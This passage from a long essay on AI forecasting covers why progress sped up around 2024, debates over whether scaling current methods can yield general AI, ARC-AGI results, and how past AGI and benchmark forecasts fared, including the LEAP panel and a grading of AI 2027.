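Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation for the change in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, some months after the change. But analysts date such a change by finding where two straight lines best fit the data, so a gap of a few months is only weak evidence against this explanation.

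If reinforcement learning is the cause, part of the speed-up is probably temporary, because a new method takes little extra computation to scale at first. If a developer spends 100 units of computation on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, raising the 1 to 10 adds only 9% to the total. Raising the 10 to 100 adds 82%, and going from 100 to 1,000 makes the total five and a half times as large. After that, the developer can expand reinforcement learning only as fast as its total computing power grows. METR gives this reason for expecting its trend to slow again.

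The choice of tests may also exaggerate the change. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and the benchmarks are full of mathematics and programming problems of this kind. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

In the spring of 2026, Todd considered several explanations for a further jump, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend:

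- **Chance or catching up.** It was a single model, and Anthropic had been behind on the index before.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Anthropic could not repeat that increase every few months.
- **General skills.** A model that has learned to plan and to correct its mistakes might be able to handle tasks of almost any length. A reader replied that junior programmers who are good at projects lasting weeks don't thereby become good at projects lasting years.
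- **Help from AI.** Todd thought that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs computing power, he estimated that this sped up overall progress only 1.2 times.

Todd found chance and the large training run the most plausible explanations, while Anthropic credited human research. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, which fits Todd's view. METR later assessed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes chance a less plausible explanation and help from AI a more plausible one. But help from AI cannot explain the change in 2024, when models were not yet much use to researchers.

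The trends kept rising after the method changed, but a forecaster who had relied on the old slope would have been badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits his March 2025 prediction that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answering time and agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028. They have so far, but his figures for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would simply continue, were too low.

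### The case that general AI needs new ideas

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough to produce general AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general AI.

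Yann LeCun gives the most detailed technical argument. He thinks a language model, which produces text one token at a time, cannot reach human-level intelligence because it lacks an internal model of how the world works, sensory contact with the world, and the ability to plan. He has also argued that small errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns from observation, such as video. It predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every detail, so in a film of a busy road it could learn where the cars will go without having to guess how each leaf will move.

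LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds systems of this kind, and he has not softened his view of language models. But his timeline is shorter than his criticism might suggest. In an October 2024 post, which Sarma and colleagues cite, he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he thought it could take much longer.

Sutskever believes the field has left an "age of scaling" and returned to an "age of research". In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every problem they can find. He said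 this might explain why models score so well on tests and then make baffling mistakes in ordinary work. His timeline was still only 5 to 20 years.

Chollet makes a similar distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones efficiently, and his opinion has moved the most. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years" by drawing the whole field into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, when it was no longer a good guide to his views. After o3 he accepted that something important had changed, but in 2025 he still argued that simply making models larger had reached its limits, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true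 generalization". When he launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, he still stressed that models handled unfamiliar situations poorly, according to Fast Company Middle East.

After GPT-6 Astra came out, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

The three men's arguments are strongest when combined. Developers can train a model to do almost anything they can describe and score, so a high score mainly shows that someone found a way to give the model practice. A person in a new job has no such preparation, yet improves over months from a small amount of experience. If general AI has to do the same, success on many benchmarks may be weak evidence of how close it is. More computation would then help models succeed on more benchmarks without giving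 them the ability to learn from so little experience.

Some results from October and November 2026 support this. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The harness may explain some of that difference, but a person who was good at the puzzles would not be almost helpless at the games.

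### What models had done by late 2026

The largest models no longer show that weakness. Winning the games in ARC-AGI-3 requires exploring, working out the rules, deciding what the goal is and planning how to reach it, which is much of what critics said language models could not do. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

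Those are the scores in the most favourable conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports lower scores on the foundation's standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Even these are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan or cope with novelty. Models have also contributed to new mathematics. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

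ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. This did the job that LeCun thought required a world model, at least in small artificial worlds, whether or not it is the kind of model he had in mind. His argument about accumulating errors is also weaker now, because a model that checks its work can notice and correct mistakes.

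Sutskever's objection has held up better. Astra needed fewer moves than most people to master a game, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Its score also depended on what it could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled once it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and condense its history when that grew too long. The model's parameters stay the same, so this is more like keeping good notes than learning a trade. It may be enough for a game that lasts an hour, but it is still unclear whether it is enough for a job that takes a year to learn.

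Progress in mathematics has a similar limit. The ARC Prize organisers concluded that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them formally. They plan to release their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and it will test whether models can invent new ideas.

A shortage of ideas doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Demis Hassabis, who says the field never left the age of research, now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He has brought his date forward even though Google DeepMind still has several technical limitations to overcome, so he evidently expects his researchers to do so quickly.

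### What counts as a current approach

People who expect current approaches to suffice can reply to the AAAI survey that those approaches keep incorporating new methods. For many researchers in 2022, "scaling up current approaches" would have meant pretraining larger models on more text. By the time AAAI published its survey, it could also have meant reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and by late 2026 it included agents with tools and memory. A respondent who thought only of pretraining when answering "unlikely" may well have been right, and general AI could still arrive early through the newer methods.

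The additions have often been ones that critics asked for. Chollet has long favoured combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system solves a problem by searching for a program that produces the right output. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competitions that does something close to this with an ordinary language model. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries a few moves at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The entry scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards. Frieder concludes that the scores came from many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

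Gary Marcus, who had spent nearly a decade campaigning for world models made of explicit symbols, found Astra's logical rules "*extraordinarily* vindicating", though he regretted how little outsiders knew about how the system worked. OpenAI could also claim the model as a success for its own programme. Its *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the product of years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Both may be right, because a network can learn to use symbols without anyone building them in.

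Small systems have improved too, which suggests that progress has come from ideas as well as scale. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's competition, which limits entrants' hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. GPT-3 was more than 2,000 times as large. But such a small model specializes in one kind of puzzle, so its score is weak evidence of general ability.

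But if "current approaches" includes whatever works next, nobody can ever show that they were insufficient, and the claim that they will suffice means only that AI researchers will succeed by doing AI research. To make the disagreement testable, the two sides would have to agree on a definition in advance. For example, they might define a current approach as a transformer that learns by predicting text and by reinforcement learning, and whose parameters stay fixed once people start using it. A system that kept adjusting its parameters as it worked would then be new. Frieder's agents would count as current, since they learned during the games only through their files and the text in front of them.

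Forecasts also depend on how quickly new methods arrive. In the earlier example, AGI required three missing breakthroughs. If breakthroughs arrive once every eight years on average, the chance of AGI within five years is 3%. If they arrive every two years, it is 46%. The reasoning models of 2024 and the agents of 2025 make a short gap look plausible, but not every new method is one of the missing breakthroughs, and some of those may be much harder to find.

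### One question and three dates

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on whether current methods suffice. Suppose that if they do, general AI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that if they don't, the chance is 3%. Both rates are invented. A forecaster who gives probability p to current methods being enough should put the chance that general AI has still not arrived after t years at

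p × 0.85^t + (1 − p) × 0.97^t

With p at 50%, this comes to just under 50% after nine years, so her median falls in the ninth year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 8% instead of 3%.

| Belief that current methods suffice | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Median | Median if the lower rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 6th year | 5th year |
| 50% | 35% | 9th year | 6th year |
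| 20% | 22% | 17th year | 8th year |

Three people who gave these answers at the end of 2026 would name 2032, 2035 and 2043. They would differ on only one question, but they would sound as if they disagreed about the whole future of AI.

Doubt about the same question accounts for most of the long tail in one person's forecast. The forecaster at 50% has an 80% interval that runs from the 2nd year to the 53rd. She gives a 29% chance to a wait of more than 20 years, and 93% of that comes from the possibility that current methods are not enough. If she learned that they were, her interval would shrink to the first 15 years. So a wide range like Ord's can come from fairly definite views about two cases and doubt about which one is true, rather than from vagueness about everything.

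The question matters less in the last column, where researchers find new methods quickly enough to raise the lower rate to 8%, and the three medians fall within three years of each other. Hassabis can therefore agree with Sutskever that ideas are missing and still give a date close to those of people who think nothing is missing.

By the same calculation, if five years pass without general AI and the forecaster learns nothing else, her confidence that current methods suffice should fall from 50% to 34%. Her median forecast would then be in the 13th year from that point, a longer wait than she expected at the start.

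## How well past forecasts have done

Famous scientists promised thinking machines within a few decades and were wrong. Researchers who decline to predict when general AI will arrive sometimes cite this history, which might lead a cautious person to say nothing or to assume that AGI is still far off. But since 2021, many of the best-measured errors have been underestimates of AI progress.

### Predictions that came too early

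In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reproduces the passage. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In the 1960s Simon expected machines to be able to do all human work by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. By 1982 he was calling the problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

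Some people infer that AI attracts hype and that today's forecasts should therefore be later. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument for the funder Open Philanthropy. One weakness is that Simon and Minsky may not have been typical. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks at six public predictions from before 1980, all of which put AI less than 30 years away. Donald Michie's 1972 survey, which covered about ten times as many people, gave a median of 50 years. His form apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the true median could have been somewhat lower. The scientists who made public predictions were more optimistic than the colleagues Michie surveyed. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers did not simply predict "twenty years" every year.

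### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study past AI forecasts systematically in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

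The predicted dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is close enough for a forecaster to sound relevant but far enough that they can retire before being proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

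Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or something else, such as a model. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

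Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession and found differences. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% for more than 75 years. Among other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. These differences undermine the claim that expertise doesn't affect what people predict, though the samples are tiny and the differences don't show which group is more accurate.

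Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed were spread over the same range of waiting times as the whole collection. They took this as a sign that newer predictions were probably just as bad. AI Impacts found a flaw in this argument too. Suppose that in 1990 half of all forecasters said "10 years" and half said "30 years". By 2012 only the 10-year forecasts could have failed, so a list of failures would contain only short forecasts. If the failures resemble the whole collection, forecasters must have changed the waiting times they predict over the years.

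A more general argument in the 2012 paper still holds after these corrections. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. General AI will arrive once, and most people who predict its date get no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala suggested breaking the problem into parts and making checkable interim predictions, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and his colleagues now do. In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also found that experts were overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

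### The errors change direction

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on the MMLU exam, but they overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

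The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

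| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may not reflect greater insight. On climate technology, the specialists were also more optimistic, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect their own fields to move fast, which happened to make them less wrong about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

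Neither group's members beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. That is encouraging for people who forecast AI from trends, though such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, and the tournament included many of both.

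In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, according to an analysis for Open Philanthropy.

### The LEAP panel

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people about every month. Unlike a one-off survey, it can show who changed their mind and whose forecasts came true. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe who took part in the first three rounds:

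| Group | People | How the Institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy researchers | 119 | Staff of institutes such as RAND and Brookings |
| Computer scientists | 76 | Citations and top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Work on leading models or at well-funded companies |
| Economists | 68 | Citations, conferences and an existing expert panel |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Earlier forecasting tournaments |
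| General public | About 1,400 | Mostly diligent participants in earlier studies |

Those who took part differed from those the Institute invited. About 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the respondents to correct for this, which barely changed the main results, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

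The Institute takes the five or six questions in each survey from research papers, the public claims of AI leaders and panellists' suggestions. It writes down in advance what will count as an answer and supplies recent figures as a starting point. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, panellists give a median and the values they think have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. For an event, they give a probability. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy.

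The prizes use scoring rules that reward honesty. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says it won't happen.

Even with this much care, so many panellists misread a question about AI in school lessons that the Institute dropped it. Questions about the distant future are also difficult because nobody can award a prize for accuracy until the answer is known.

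The panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the announcement gives a stricter-sounding version, which requires better than top human performance.)

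The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances for experts:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

These figures imply that the experts see a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, not 2050. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Also, the question asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a system first meets the definition.

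In the same survey, the median expert predicted that AI's time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. By then, most of the growth that experts expected in eight months had already happened.

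### Who came closest in 2025 and 2026?

In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress, and that AI researchers had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. As a rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

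| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026. Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
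| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were too low, though he had expected more than most panellists. He says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misjudged growth from a low score. A score that doubles at each step goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and expects the same two-point gain at each later step will predict 10%.

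Todd has a stake in finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI, because it helps to vindicate him. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and benchmarks and revenue happened to grow unusually fast in this period. But he reports his own misses and says that his revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

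Company leaders look much worse in a different selection of predictions. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks the public predictions it considers loudest. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them wrong. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The ledger also counts Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, since it implied that AI would replace them by 2021. A ledger like this marks a prediction wrong even if it comes true six months late, while Todd's rule of thumb would treat it as nearly right. Todd's rule also allows for a wait three times as long as the leaders said, which is a small error for a product launch but would turn "AGI in three years" into nine.

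Some forecasts have been good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of forecasts for the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and on a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%), but overestimated the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). Todd later gave a lower FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 than respondents had given for the end of 2025, so using their figure would have made his forecast more accurate.

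Longer forecasts have occasionally held up too. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* described their forecasts as "just right" overall, although AI had reached some milestones earlier than predicted and others had not been reached by their predicted dates.

### Mathematics

The largest recent error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, 21 months after the survey, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

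LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, but their question was easier, since it also counted AI that "substantially assists" in a solution. The median expert put the chance of that by 2040 at 60%, while a quarter put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

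Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why some forecasts are so hard. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of money and work, from "insight", which depends on an unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a great problem. In 2012 the hypothesis had been open for 153 years, so few people would have bet on a proof within another 14 years. Their warning about insight is usually a reason to expect delays, but in this case the proof came early, perhaps because developers' steady work on AI produced a machine that could supply the ideas.

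This success is not a reliable sign that AGI is equally close. In the 2023 survey, researchers on average expected AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems slightly later than they expected it to do every human task. But mathematics came first, and AI's ability to do many ordinary jobs is still disputed. The researchers therefore misjudged both the speed of progress and which tasks would be hardest. A forecaster who now shifts every date by the same amount would be assuming that the researchers got the order right.

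### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so its writers could check them against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the scenario. If the scenario has something happening 12 months after publication and it takes 18, the pace is 67%. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

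The results were uneven. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. There are two figures because the graph that the forecasters originally published contained an error and did not match their model.

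A preliminary update in July raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%, which he thinks makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The writers graded their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. But they published the predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so a sceptic can recalculate the result.

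The grades cover only the less dramatic part of the scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly. A forecaster could be right about revenue and benchmarks in 2025 and still be wrong about whether such a takeoff will happen.

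### Does a record of error favour a late date?

These forecasts mostly concern benchmarks and revenue over one to three years. They help in deciding whose next benchmark forecast to trust, but are much weaker evidence about who can predict when general AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. The 2022 tournament also gives little reason to think that people who are accurate on short-term questions will be accurate on long-term ones. Participants who did well on the short-term questions held much the same views on long-term risks as those who did badly.

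The failed AGI dates of the past are also misleading because, until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have been too early. The list of failures would look the same whether AGI was one year away or 100. If Chen's group is right that current models already qualify as AGI, the survey dates of 2040 and 2047 were too late.

Predictions about AI may be biased toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and that bold predictions are more likely to get published. It still describes such predictions as potentially informative. Forecasters can reasonably shift their dates somewhat later to correct for this bias, but the recent benchmark errors are also a reason to shift them earlier.

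Large errors in both directions should make a forecast wider. Simon and Newell's ten years for chess became 39, about four times as long. The median LEAP expert expected AI to need about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is ten years away. The table shows what happens if she decides that her 80% interval should allow for an error of a factor of two, or of four, in either direction. (It assumes a bell curve for the logarithm of the wait.)

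| Error she allows for | 80% interval | Chance of arrival within 3 years | Chance of a wait longer than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 to 20 years | 1% | 2% |
| Fourfold | 2.5 to 40 years | 13% | 15% |

Her median stays where it was, but she now has to take both a very early and a very late arrival seriously. Someone who responds to this history by saying only "it will probably take longer than people think" has corrected for Simon's mistake but ignored the mathematicians' surprise. The record is therefore a good reason to avoid naming a single year, but it doesn't justify planning as though nothing will happen soon.

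One of the tournament's questions about AGI is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should put 90% of her trust in the specialists. If he doesn't, she should put only 52% in the superforecasters, since both groups expected that outcome.
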